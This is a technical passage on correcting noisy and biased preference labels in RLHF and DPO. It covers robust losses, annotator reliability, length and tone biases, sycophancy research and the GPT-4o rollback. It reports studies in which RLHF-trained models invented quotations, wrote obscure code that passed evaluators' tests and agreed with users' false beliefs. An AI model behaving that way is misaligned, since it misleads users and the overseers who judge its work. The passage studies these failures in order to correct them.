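$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(y_w \succ y_l) + \varepsilon\,\ell(y_l \succ y_w)$$

At ε = 0.2 the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. This keeps the model from becoming too sure of any single label: even if every label favors A, the fitted probability settles at 80%. But smoothing shrinks the gaps a second time rather than undoing the effect of flips. Labels that favor A 74% of the time give a fitted probability of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.74, or 64%. The true gap of 2.2, which flips had reduced to 1.05, is now 0.59.

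Chowdhury and colleagues designed robust DPO to remove the bias. Their loss subtracts the second term and rescales the result:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(y_w \succ y_l) - \varepsilon\,\ell(y_l \succ y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

At ε = 0.2 the weights are 4/3 and −1/3. Suppose the true label is A. With probability 0.8 the recorded label is also A, and the loss is $\tfrac43\ell(A \succ B) - \tfrac13\ell(B \succ A)$. With probability 0.2 the recorded label is B, and the two weights swap. On average the coefficient of $\ell(A \succ B)$ is 0.8 × 4/3 − 0.2 × 1/3 = 1, and the coefficient of $\ell(B \succ A)$ is 0.2 × 4/3 − 0.8 × 1/3 = 0, so the average loss equals the loss on the clean label.

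Some later papers confuse the two formulas. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) prints the smoothing formula, with its plus sign, under the name rDPO, the usual abbreviation for robust DPO. Its benchmark table includes scores for rDPO, so it is unclear which of the two losses produced them. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) distinguishes the two losses and describes the smoothing loss as biased.

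A third option is to include the flips in the likelihood. If the model gives the recorded label probability $\hat p$ and the flip rate is $\varepsilon$, the loss is $-\log\big((1-\varepsilon)\hat p + \varepsilon(1-\hat p)\big)$. Chowdhury and colleagues call this loss biased too, because its average differs from the clean loss. But with the right flip rate and enough data, the same model minimizes both losses, which is what matters for training.

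We can compare the losses by how hard a label pulls on the score gap. Suppose the current gap is 2.2, the correct value, and 20% of labels flip at random, so 74% of the recorded labels favor A:

| Loss, with ε = 0.2 | Pull of a label for A | Pull of a label for B | Effect on a correct gap of 2.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.10 | 0.90 | Shrinks toward 1.05 |
| Label smoothing | −0.10 | 0.70 | Shrinks toward 0.59 |
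| Robust DPO | 0.43 | 1.23 | Stays at 2.2 |
| Flips in the likelihood | 0.07 | 0.21 | Stays at 2.2 |

In the last two rows, a label for B pushes the gap down 2.85 times as hard as a label for A pushes it up. Labels for A are 2.85 times as common, so the two effects cancel. Under smoothing, even a label for A pushes the gap down.

A drawback of robust DPO is that its pull on a label never falls below 1/3 at this flip rate, even when the model already fits the label perfectly. This is safe if the model has to treat similar pairs alike, because wrong labels then offset right ones. But a model that can memorize individual labels can lower the loss without limit by pushing every gap further in the direction of its label, even when the label is wrong. The theory in *Provably Robust DPO* avoids this by assuming that the model's parameters are bounded.

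Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction on a task in which a small language model continues movie reviews and a sentiment classifier rewards positive ones. They flipped 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO reached an average reward of 0.99, as good as DPO on clean data. Plain DPO reached 0.88, and DPO with smoothing reached 0.83. Smoothing did help when they used the losses to train a separate reward model instead. The rewards were then 0.78 without a correction, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the robust loss.

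These tests suit robust DPO because the flips were random and the researchers knew the rate. Robust DPO's advantage was smaller on dialogue data from Anthropic, with ε set to 0.1. Llama-2-7B improved on its starting win rate by 51.2% with robust DPO, 45.8% with plain DPO and 39.2% with smoothing.

### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

A developer rarely knows ε. If the true rate is 20% and the developer assumes $\hat\varepsilon$, robust DPO fits the probability $(q - \hat\varepsilon)/(1 - 2\hat\varepsilon)$. For the pair with a true gap of 2.2, this gives:

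| Assumed flip rate | Gap fitted by robust DPO | Gap fitted by label smoothing |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 10% | 1.39 | 0.81 |
| 20% | 2.20 | 0.59 |
| 25% | 3.89 | 0.49 |
| 30% | grows without limit | 0.39 |

Assuming too low a flip rate leaves part of the shrinkage in place, which is still better than no correction. Assuming too high a rate is more dangerous, because once it reaches the share of labels that favor the less popular response (26% here), the formula requires a probability of at least 100% and the gap grows without limit. On a pair with a true preference of 99%, this already happens at an assumed rate of 20.6%. The likelihood version has the same breaking point, though it pushes the gap up more weakly as the gap grows. Smoothing never breaks down this way, which may be one reason to use it despite its bias.

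A single pair isn't enough to estimate the flip rate, because a 74% majority is equally consistent with a true preference of 90% and 20% flips, 80% and 10% flips, or 74% and no flips. Pairs where the answer is beyond doubt are more informative. If 20% of their labels are wrong, uncertainty about the answer can't explain the errors.

Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing $\varepsilon$ by cross-validation, which means trying several values and comparing the trained models on held-out data. This can work even if some held-out labels are flipped too. A model that ranks a share $a$ of pairs correctly will match $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)a$ of these labels on average, so a more accurate model still tends to score higher. But if 20% of the labels are flipped, a perfect model would match only 80% of them, and the differences between models' scores would shrink by 40%.

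### Estimating an error rate for each label

Annotators make more mistakes on some pairs than on others, so several methods replace the constant ε with an estimate for each label. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), which uses the likelihood correction with a separate flip rate for each pair. A small logistic regression predicts that rate from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable their text is to the language model, and the scores the model implies for them. The annotator's choice can't be inferred from these inputs. Training starts with the flip predictor, then alternates between updating the predictor and updating the language model. If the predicted rate for a pair exceeds 50%, the loss treats the rejected response as the better one.

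To test FA-DPO, Xu and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the labels in two datasets. For Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, the results on the UltraFeedback dataset were:

| Method | Ranking accuracy, no added flips | Ranking accuracy, 20% flips | Ranking accuracy, 40% flips | Win rate, 40% flips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% | 64.4% |
| Label smoothing | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% | 67.1% |
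| Robust DPO | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% | 57.8% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% | 69.8% |

The win rate is how often a trained model's responses are judged better than the starting model's. With 40% of labels flipped, plain DPO ranked held-out pairs barely better than chance but still won 64% of these comparisons, so ranking accuracy can exaggerate the damage to the responses. With Llama-3.1-8B at the same flip rate, FA-DPO did much better than the best alternative on both measures, with 78.9% accuracy against 66.6% and a 68.5% win rate against 56.1%.

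The researchers created the flips in a way that favors their method, FA-DPO. They scored each pair with a logistic formula built on the same kinds of features that FA-DPO uses, then flipped every pair above a threshold and no others. A constant flip rate describes such data very badly, whereas FA-DPO can learn where the threshold lies, even though it could use only the length features in these tests. The comparison without added flips is closer to ordinary use. In that comparison, FA-DPO beat the next-best method by 2.3 points in accuracy and fell 0.15 points behind the best method in win rate.

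Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate the reliability of annotators instead of pairs. Their method alternates between judging the labels and training on them, an approach that dates back to a 1979 method for combining the reports of unreliable observers. Let η be an annotator's estimated reliability and $\hat p$ the probability that the current model gives to their label. The probability that the label is correct is then

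$$w = \frac{\hat p\,\eta}{\hat p\,\eta + (1-\hat p)(1-\eta)}$$

For an annotator with a reliability of 0.8, a label gets a confidence of 0.97 if the model assigns it a probability of 90%, and 0.31 if the model assigns it 10%. The training step then weights the recorded label by this confidence, $w$, and the opposite label by $1-w$. The annotator's new reliability is the average confidence in their labels.

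In the DPO version of Cao and colleagues' loss, the net pull toward the recorded label is $w - \hat p$, which is positive whenever η is above one half. Their algorithm recalculates $w$ before each update, so doubtful labels from such an annotator lose most of their influence, but the pull does not reverse, although Cao and colleagues describe the loss as reversing direction for labels with low confidence. For equal error rates, this pull is identical to FA-DPO's. The methods differ in whether the error rate comes from the features of the pair or the annotator's record.

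The researchers prove that the reliability estimates converge to the true values if the model's probabilities are already perfectly calibrated. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could cause the method to treat the wrong labels as reliable. In a test with artificially flipped labels, the estimates closely tracked the true reliabilities.

On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses, RE-PO raised the length-adjusted win rate of a DPO-trained Mistral-7B from 28.5% to 35.5%. Smoothing reached 29.7% and robust DPO 28.1%. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 40.8% with plain DPO, 44.1% with RE-PO, 41.3% with smoothing and 37.3% with robust DPO. Smoothing did better than RE-PO in some cases, such as with a DPO variant called CPO on Mistral (28.5% against 27.6%).

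The seven-point gain on Mistral depended on starting the reliability estimate at 0.9. With starting values of 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55, the gain over plain DPO was only 2.4 to 2.9 points. The dataset also had no annotator identities, so the method treated all labels as the work of one annotator. A better test used MultiPref, which has labels from 227 identified people, and RE-PO raised the win rate by 3.0 points for Mistral and 4.4 for Llama. Nobody knows which labels in these datasets are wrong, so higher win rates don't prove that the method found the errors.

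*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* proposes SelectiveRM, a method that leaves out some of the data. It matches labeled examples with the reward model's predictions so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. The mismatch is larger if the two texts differ in meaning, or if the label differs from the predicted score. Ordinary optimal transport has to match every example, so wrong labels still influence training. SelectiveRM matches only a share κ of the data and leaves out the examples with the largest mismatch. In the tests, the best κ was close to one minus the error rate, so the developer again needs a rough idea of how many labels are wrong.

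The tests used labels on single responses instead of comparisons, so they are only indirect evidence about preference labels. After the researchers flipped some training labels, SelectiveRM reduced the mean squared error on the clean test set from 0.083 to 0.063 for HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 for UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 for PKU-SafeRLHF. The strongest of 15 general-purpose methods for noisy labels reached 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062. Most of SelectiveRM's improvement came from leaving examples out, since its errors without the comparison of meanings were 0.065, 0.109 and 0.062. Language models trained against the resulting reward models also scored somewhat higher on safety tests. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's score on HarmBench rose from 0.727 to 0.745.

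### Surprising labels that are correct

FA-DPO, RE-PO and SelectiveRM all reduce the influence of labels that contradict what the model has learned so far. Many of these labels are wrong, but some are correct labels on unusual pairs, which may be the only examples that could teach the model an exception.

Suppose that in 950 of 1,000 pairs the more detailed answer is better, while in the other 50 the more detailed answer contains a serious mistake and is worse. Each pair has one label, and 20% of labels flip at random. Early in training, the model has learned only that more detailed answers are better. Its predictions will then disagree with 230 labels, of which 190 are wrong labels on the ordinary pairs and 40 are correct labels on the pairs where the detailed answer is worse.

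If the developer deletes all 230, the share of wrong labels falls from 20% to 1.3%. But the only labels left on the unusual pairs are the 10 wrong ones, so a model can only learn the opposite of the exception from them. Before the cleaning, 80% of the labels on those pairs were right, and a model could have learned the exception.

Reducing the weight of surprising labels is safer than deleting them. Suppose the model gives the correct answer on each unusual pair a probability of 5%. With the error rate correctly set to 20%, the likelihood correction still pulls the model in the right direction on these pairs, but with only about an eighth of the force of plain DPO. The pull weakens as the probability of the correct answer falls, and at 0.1% a correct label has almost no effect.

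Estimating reliability from the same model can make this worse. For example, a specialist might label only the unusual pairs and get 80% of them right. If RE-PO starts with the correct reliability of 0.8 and updates it fully before the model improves, its new estimate is 0.34. RE-PO would then treat the specialist's labels as more likely wrong than right and start training the model toward the opposite answers.

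We can't tell from the published tests how often this happens. Xu and colleagues mention that sample-selection methods can discard correct samples, but their main results, like those for RE-PO and SelectiveRM, are averages over whole test sets. In the example above, a model that got every unusual pair wrong could still score 95%. Cao and colleagues present low-confidence labels that do look wrong, but selected examples don't show how many correct labels also lost weight.

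A developer could measure this by asking people to judge the surprising labels again. In the example, that would take 230 judgments instead of 1,000 and save the 40 correct labels, provided the second group of annotators notices the mistakes in the detailed answers.

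## Biases that annotators share

Even when annotators work independently, the same feature of a response can mislead all of them. Suppose the shorter of two responses is better by 0.5 on the Bradley-Terry scale, but annotators give the longer one an extra 1.0 for its length, which adds nothing of value. The shorter response then trails by 0.5, so annotators pick it only about 38% of the time (σ(−0.5)).

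In general, annotators with a shared bias act on the score

$$\tilde r(x, y) = r(x, y) + b\,f(x, y)$$

where $r$ is the score under the target judgment, $f$ measures a feature such as length, and $b$ is the weight that annotators give the feature beyond what it is worth. Averaging doesn't remove the extra term, because it is the same for everyone. In the example, the majority of eleven labels is wrong 80% of the time, and the majority of 101 more than 99%.

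Correcting for random flips makes this worse. For any assumed flip rate ε between zero and one half, the corrected share $(q-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$ is farther from 50% than the observed share $q$, on the same side. With ε at 0.2, the shorter response's 38% becomes 30%, and its deficit grows from 0.5 to 0.87. Only a flip rate of 100% would recover the true 62%, and assuming that rate would reverse every unbiased pair in the dataset.

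A shared bias is also hard to detect in the data. Random flips produce score gaps that don't sum consistently across pairs, but annotators with a shared bias choose according to a single score that includes the bias, so the Bradley-Terry model fits their labels perfectly. If the bias is toward length, people with good reason to value length that much would produce the same labels. To distinguish the bias from a justified preference, researchers need other evidence, such as an independent check of the facts or pairs that differ only in length.

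Small biases can matter too. In a hypothetical example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, working conditions affect a fifth of the labels and make those labels 15 percentage points more likely to favor one kind of response. On an evenly matched pair, the share of labels favoring that kind rises from 50% to 53%, which adds 0.12 to the fitted score gap. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, this multiplies the trained model's odds of writing the favored response rather than the other by 3.3.

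### Length and formatting

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked annotators to score responses from 1 to 5. Longer responses scored higher, until they became repetitive. Longer responses often contain more useful information, so this result doesn't show a bias.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to separate the effects of padding, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness from the effects of content. A language model rewrote a response to add one of these features, then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that they wouldn't mistake the effects of rewriting for the effects of the feature. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority vote with the choices of reward models and of language models acting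 as judges.

On average, the added feature had a slight negative correlation with people's preferences (−0.12) and a positive correlation with those of a strong reward model (+0.36). The models chose the list over plain prose 89.5% of the time and the padded answer over the concise one 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, their choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs.

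The training data may partly explain this. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the dataset used to train all four reward models, the preferred response was the one with a list in 65.5% of the pairs where only one response had a list. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A reward model trained on such data can learn to score a response higher just for containing a list.

We can't infer from a biased reward model that its annotators had the same bias. They may have chosen answers with lists because the better answers happened to contain them. Reward models and people agreed most about lists, with about 15% disagreement, so much of the preference for lists seems to be real. For vagueness and jargon, reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs.

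### Confident tone and factual errors

The main experiment by Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They asked language models to summarize news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to sound either cautious and unsure or authoritative and persuasive. One group of annotators marked errors in the responses, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked a subset of 300 examples carefully themselves. Leaving out refusals to answer, the shares of responses marked as containing a factual error were:

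| Tone the model was told to use | Marked by annotators | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Assertive responses contained about twice as many errors as cautious ones by the researchers' count, but less than a third as many by the annotators' count. The cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong, but this doesn't explain why annotators missed so many more errors in the assertive ones. Complex language had no comparable effect on annotators, who reported factual errors in 5.1% of simply worded responses and 4.4% of complex ones.

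The researchers don't regard their checks as strictly unbiased, and the language models date from 2023. Still, the experiment shows how a preference label can go wrong even when the annotator cares about accuracy. A separate group's scores for overall quality correlated strongly with assertiveness (0.68). That correlation alone doesn't prove bias, because good answers may also sound more confident. In another part of the study, factual errors lowered quality scores much less than refusals did.

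### Wrong answers that persuade

If annotators reward answers that sound right, training may produce more of them. The best-known evidence comes from Wen and colleagues, whose evaluators accepted more wrong answers after RLHF. In their reading task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. Evaluators had three minutes and access to the passage. After the model was trained against a reward model built for this task, the evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than guessing. With a reward model trained on votes from Arena, it rose from 40.8% to 48.2%. When evaluators judged programs, it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

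The evaluators put in as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's. The trained model invented quotations and statistics that sounded authoritative. It also wrote tangled programs that were hard to read but passed the few tests evaluators wrote for them. When the researchers instead trained a model on actual correctness, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

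A later reanalysis by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. The original code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the reading questions became unanswerable, and the reward model never saw the passage. Training therefore could not reward answers for being correct, but it could still reward them for being persuasive. The code also cut short about a third of the programming prompts.

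Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three experiments, but gave both models the full passage, used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original setup, it had fallen slightly while the reward rose. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall, so the missing text alone does not explain the original pattern.

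They did not repeat the human study, so its measurements of the evaluators' mistakes still stand. It is now uncertain how often normal RLHF would cause these mistakes. Cases where annotators can't check an answer still seem worrying, because the annotators are then in much the same position as the reward model that never saw the passage.

### Agreement with the user

A model is sycophantic if it agrees with or flatters users when the facts or good judgment don't support doing so. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a source of this behavior in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs, and then fitted a logistic regression to predict the annotator's choice from those features.

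Any single feature changed the chance of a response being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points when the other features were held equal. Agreement with the user consistently had one of the strongest effects, though truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

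The researchers also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. They compared corrections with a response that defended the misconception, the one a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, scored the defense above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the defense, but on the hardest misconceptions the defense still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access and had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so many who chose the defense were probably just persuaded by it.

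Agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, however. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore used a language model to judge both how far a response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. Its judgments matched human ones on about 92% of test items. They applied it to HH-RLHF, to votes from Arena and to Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which it agreed less:

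| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two responses most often agreed equally with the user. The overall preference for agreement is modest, and some of it is deserved. But Arena voters favored agreement most strongly on invalid moral and interpersonal claims, where it does the most harm. The preference was stronger at high stakes than at low stakes on Arena (16.3 points against 7.8) but weaker in HH-RLHF (2.9 against 12.5).

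Even well-deserved preferences can mislead a reward model. If most users in a dataset are right, the model may learn that agreement is good and favor it even when users are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point to this risk, but their analysis of the labels doesn't show how often it happens.

### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a preference for agreement in the reward makes a model more sycophantic. Take a prompt that contains a false belief. Let $A$ be 1 if a response endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. For the ideal solution of the RLHF objective, the change in the rate of agreement is

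$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(A,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

with both quantities calculated over the starting model's responses. Agreement becomes more common exactly when the responses that agree have a higher average value of $e^{r/\beta}$ than the others.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, β is 0.5, and every agreeing response scores 0.5 higher than every correction. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.5/0.5}$, or 2.7, so the rate rises to 40%. If the starting model had agreed only 1% of the time, the rate would rise to 2.7%. A reward that favors a mistake therefore does fairly little harm if the starting model almost never makes that mistake.

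With weak optimization, only the average scores matter, but strong optimization depends much more on the highest scores, which can reverse the outcome. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing responses score 0 and the rest score 3, so corrections score higher on average. Starting again from 20%, agreement falls to 17% when β is 2 but rises to 58% when β is 0.5, because training shifts so much weight to the few persuasive responses that score 3.

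Shapira and colleagues also traced the reward back to the labels. When the Bradley-Terry model fits the annotators' choices, agreement gets the higher average reward if the log-odds that annotators prefer it, averaged over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response, is positive. Agreement can therefore win most pairs and still get the lower average reward. For example, if annotators favor agreement 55% of the time on nine pairs and only 5% of the time on a tenth, the average log-odds is about −0.11, so correction gets the higher average reward.

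To measure how often rewards favor agreement, they had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Sampling more responses and keeping the highest-scoring one made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. The model was explicitly told to agree or correct, so the percentage might be different for a model left to answer freely.

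They conjecture that labels favor agreement more when the annotator also wrote the prompt, since someone who holds a misconception may reward a response for sharing it. The Arena result for invalid moral claims fits this, because Arena users vote on answers to their own prompts. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and for contested factual claims Arena's preference for agreement was slightly smaller than HH-RLHF's.

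### The GPT-4o rollback

The clearest public case of excessive agreement in a deployed product happened in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT, on April 25. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided the behavior was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

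OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, gave a fuller account. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single responses, along with changes to how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback can favor agreeable responses, and the company thought it had probably amplified the shift.

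So user feedback was probably one cause among several. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the feedback signal while keeping the other changes.

The same bias may have affected both the training and the tests. OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive user results. If users reward flattery, a test based on what users like will not reveal that a model flatters too much. OpenAI later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behavior block a release even when user tests look good.

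### When a preference is not a bias

People may like longer or warmer answers, in which case a developer who removes that preference is overruling them. Whether the preference counts as a bias depends on the target judgment. Warmth belongs in the true score $r$ if the target is how much the user enjoys the answer, but any credit for warmth is a bias if the target is whether the medical advice is correct.

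Once a developer has chosen the target, one kind of experiment that can help is to change only the feature and keep the content the same. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people still mostly preferred lists when the content was nearly identical, which looks like a sincere taste for an easier format. On average, though, they slightly disliked the added features, which suggests that in ordinary data people often choose answers with such features for their content.

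Another method is to ask annotators a question to which the feature is irrelevant. A person may prefer a confident tone, but tone has no bearing on whether a statement is true. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, the errors that annotators missed are therefore better evidence of bias than the high scores they gave assertive answers for quality.

To test for a bias toward agreement, researchers can reverse the user's stated opinion while leaving the facts alone. If annotators then switch to the response that matches the new opinion, they are rewarding agreement instead of accuracy. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends this kind of test, with separate measures of agreement and correctness so that politeness doesn't count as endorsing a false claim. Researchers can also show annotators the consequences of an answer, as in the television-shopping study, and see whether they still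 prefer it.

### Instructions and help for annotators

A rubric, or list of criteria for judging a response, can draw annotators' attention to qualities they would otherwise neglect. Hosking and colleagues found that annotators who had checked for specific errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely. But the same annotators missed most factual errors, despite instructions to look facts up. They also reported more factual errors in responses that belonged to a different prompt, although answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. Their general impression of a response seems to have influenced their judgment of each criterion.

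Better access to evidence may help more than better instructions. In an experiment by Chandna and colleagues, restoring the missing passages made models much more accurate, although this result is for models and not human annotators. Developers can give annotators the source text, test results or more time. This works only for claims that someone can check, and the developer has to know that factual errors are the problem.

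Rubrics for AI judges can introduce a bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make a language model favor agreement when it judged responses. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with rubrics that either emphasized or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the rubrics that emphasized the values. Randomly chosen values raised it in some cases and lowered it in others.

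### Removing the effect of a known feature

Statistical control for style adds the suspect feature to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + b\,(f_A - f_B)\big)$$

The analyst fits the scores and $b$ together, then ranks responses or models by $r$ alone. In the opening example, removing the length bonus of 1.0 puts the shorter response back ahead by 0.5. The length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 use the same idea.

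This works best for comparing whole models, because each model has one overall score but writes answers of many lengths. A flexible reward model that scores single responses can include the effect of length in $r$, so the developer has to prevent this during training. For example, the developer can train a reward model with two outputs, one that tracks length and one that is kept uncorrelated with it, and then discard the length output.

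Both methods can remove too much. If longer answers score 1.0 higher on average, and 0.6 of that is for useful detail, removing the full 1.0 undervalues detailed answers by 0.6. The labels alone don't show how much of the 1.0 is for useful detail.

A developer can also subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement with false beliefs more common. In the example where agreeing responses score 0.5 higher, the penalty is 0.5, which would keep agreement at its starting rate of 20% instead of letting it rise to 40%. They did not test this penalty in training, though they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy. The penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement and a way to know which beliefs are false. If the detector misses some forms of agreement, training can favor responses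 that use them.

Sharma and colleagues tried the simpler method of placing an explicit request for truthful answers before the conversation that the reward model scored. The responses chosen with this version were less sycophantic than those chosen with the ordinary reward model, but far more improvement was possible. On the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary reward model's choice from 4,096 responses was sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal reward model that always preferred truthful responses.

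### Training on counterfactual pairs

Training on counterfactual pairs directly teaches a reward model not to reward a particular feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote responses to add padding, jargon or another suspect feature, labeled the rewritten versions as worse, and trained reward models further on these pairs. The models' average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average difference between how often models and people chose the altered response fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same.

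The models improved but still disagreed with people on nearly a third of these pairs. Always labeling the altered version as worse is also risky when people sincerely like the feature, as they seem to with lists. The reward model could then learn to penalize lists even where they help. A developer can reduce that risk by asking people to judge the new pairs and using their majority vote as the label.

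These corrections act only on features that someone has identified. Suppose the longer response in the opening example is also formatted as a list, and annotators give lists an undeserved bonus of 0.7. After the developer removes the entire length bonus, the better response still trails by 0.2, and most annotators' labels still favor the worse one.

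## Answers that change with wording, order and occasion

Annotators with a shared bias make the same mistake, but an annotator can also contradict themselves when the wording, order, scale or occasion of a question changes. For example, an annotator who chooses whichever response appears on the right will change their answer when the two responses swap places. A single label caused by this context-dependent inconsistency looks just like a random flip. But the change follows something in the question or its setting, so a developer can detect it by asking again.

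Suppose an annotator gets 20% of labels wrong. If the errors are random flips, two labels the annotator gives the same pair will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), whether or not the wording changes. Suppose instead that the annotator gets no labels wrong under one wording and 40% wrong under another. Two labels then disagree 24% of the time on average if the wording stays the same, but 40% of the time if it changes. The extra disagreement equals $(e_1 - e_2)^2$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the error rates under the two wordings. This assumes that the annotator judges the pair afresh each time instead of remembering the earlier answer.

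### Answers without settled opinions

Survey researchers found this problem long before anyone trained language models on preferences. In work published in 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the answers were so weakly related that many people seemed to have no stable opinion, which was early evidence of "non-attitudes". Later surveys showed that results can change dramatically when people are allowed to answer "don't know".

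Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. He and Sarah Lichtenstein had earlier found that people may choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied framing, in which different descriptions of the same facts lead to different choices. For instance, a treatment with a 90% survival rate sounds better than one with a 10% mortality rate.

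Non-attitudes do limited harm if people without a preference choose at random. If a share ν of labels are coin tosses spread evenly over the data, they have the same effect as randomly flipping ν/2 of the labels, so 20% non-attitudes act like 10% random flips. If they occur only on pairs with no real difference, such as two equally good greetings, an even split is the right result. They do more harm when people choose based on something irrelevant, such as the position of a response, because a reward model may learn that pattern.

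### Four types of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues brought these ideas to RLHF in a 2026 paper arguing that developers should check whether labels reflect preferences before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four types of answer:

- A non-attitude contains no information about what the person values.
- A constructed preference is a judgment that someone forms on the spot. It contains some information about what they value, but they might answer differently in another setting.
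- A measurement artifact results from a fault in the process, such as a confusing scale or an annotator who didn't read the response.
- A genuine preference reflects a real view, although that view may not be fully settled.

Critics could reply that the Bradley-Terry model already allows for variable answers, since it can treat someone's choice of A in 75% of settings as a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such labels can be reasonable, but object that the model can't distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from choices that depend on surface wording.

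The researchers propose four tests. A developer can repeat a question later, reword it without changing its meaning, reverse the order of the responses, or compare answers to different questions about the same value. For two-way choices, the score is the share of repeated questions that get the same answer. For ratings out of 100, they suggest allowing a difference of about 15 points.

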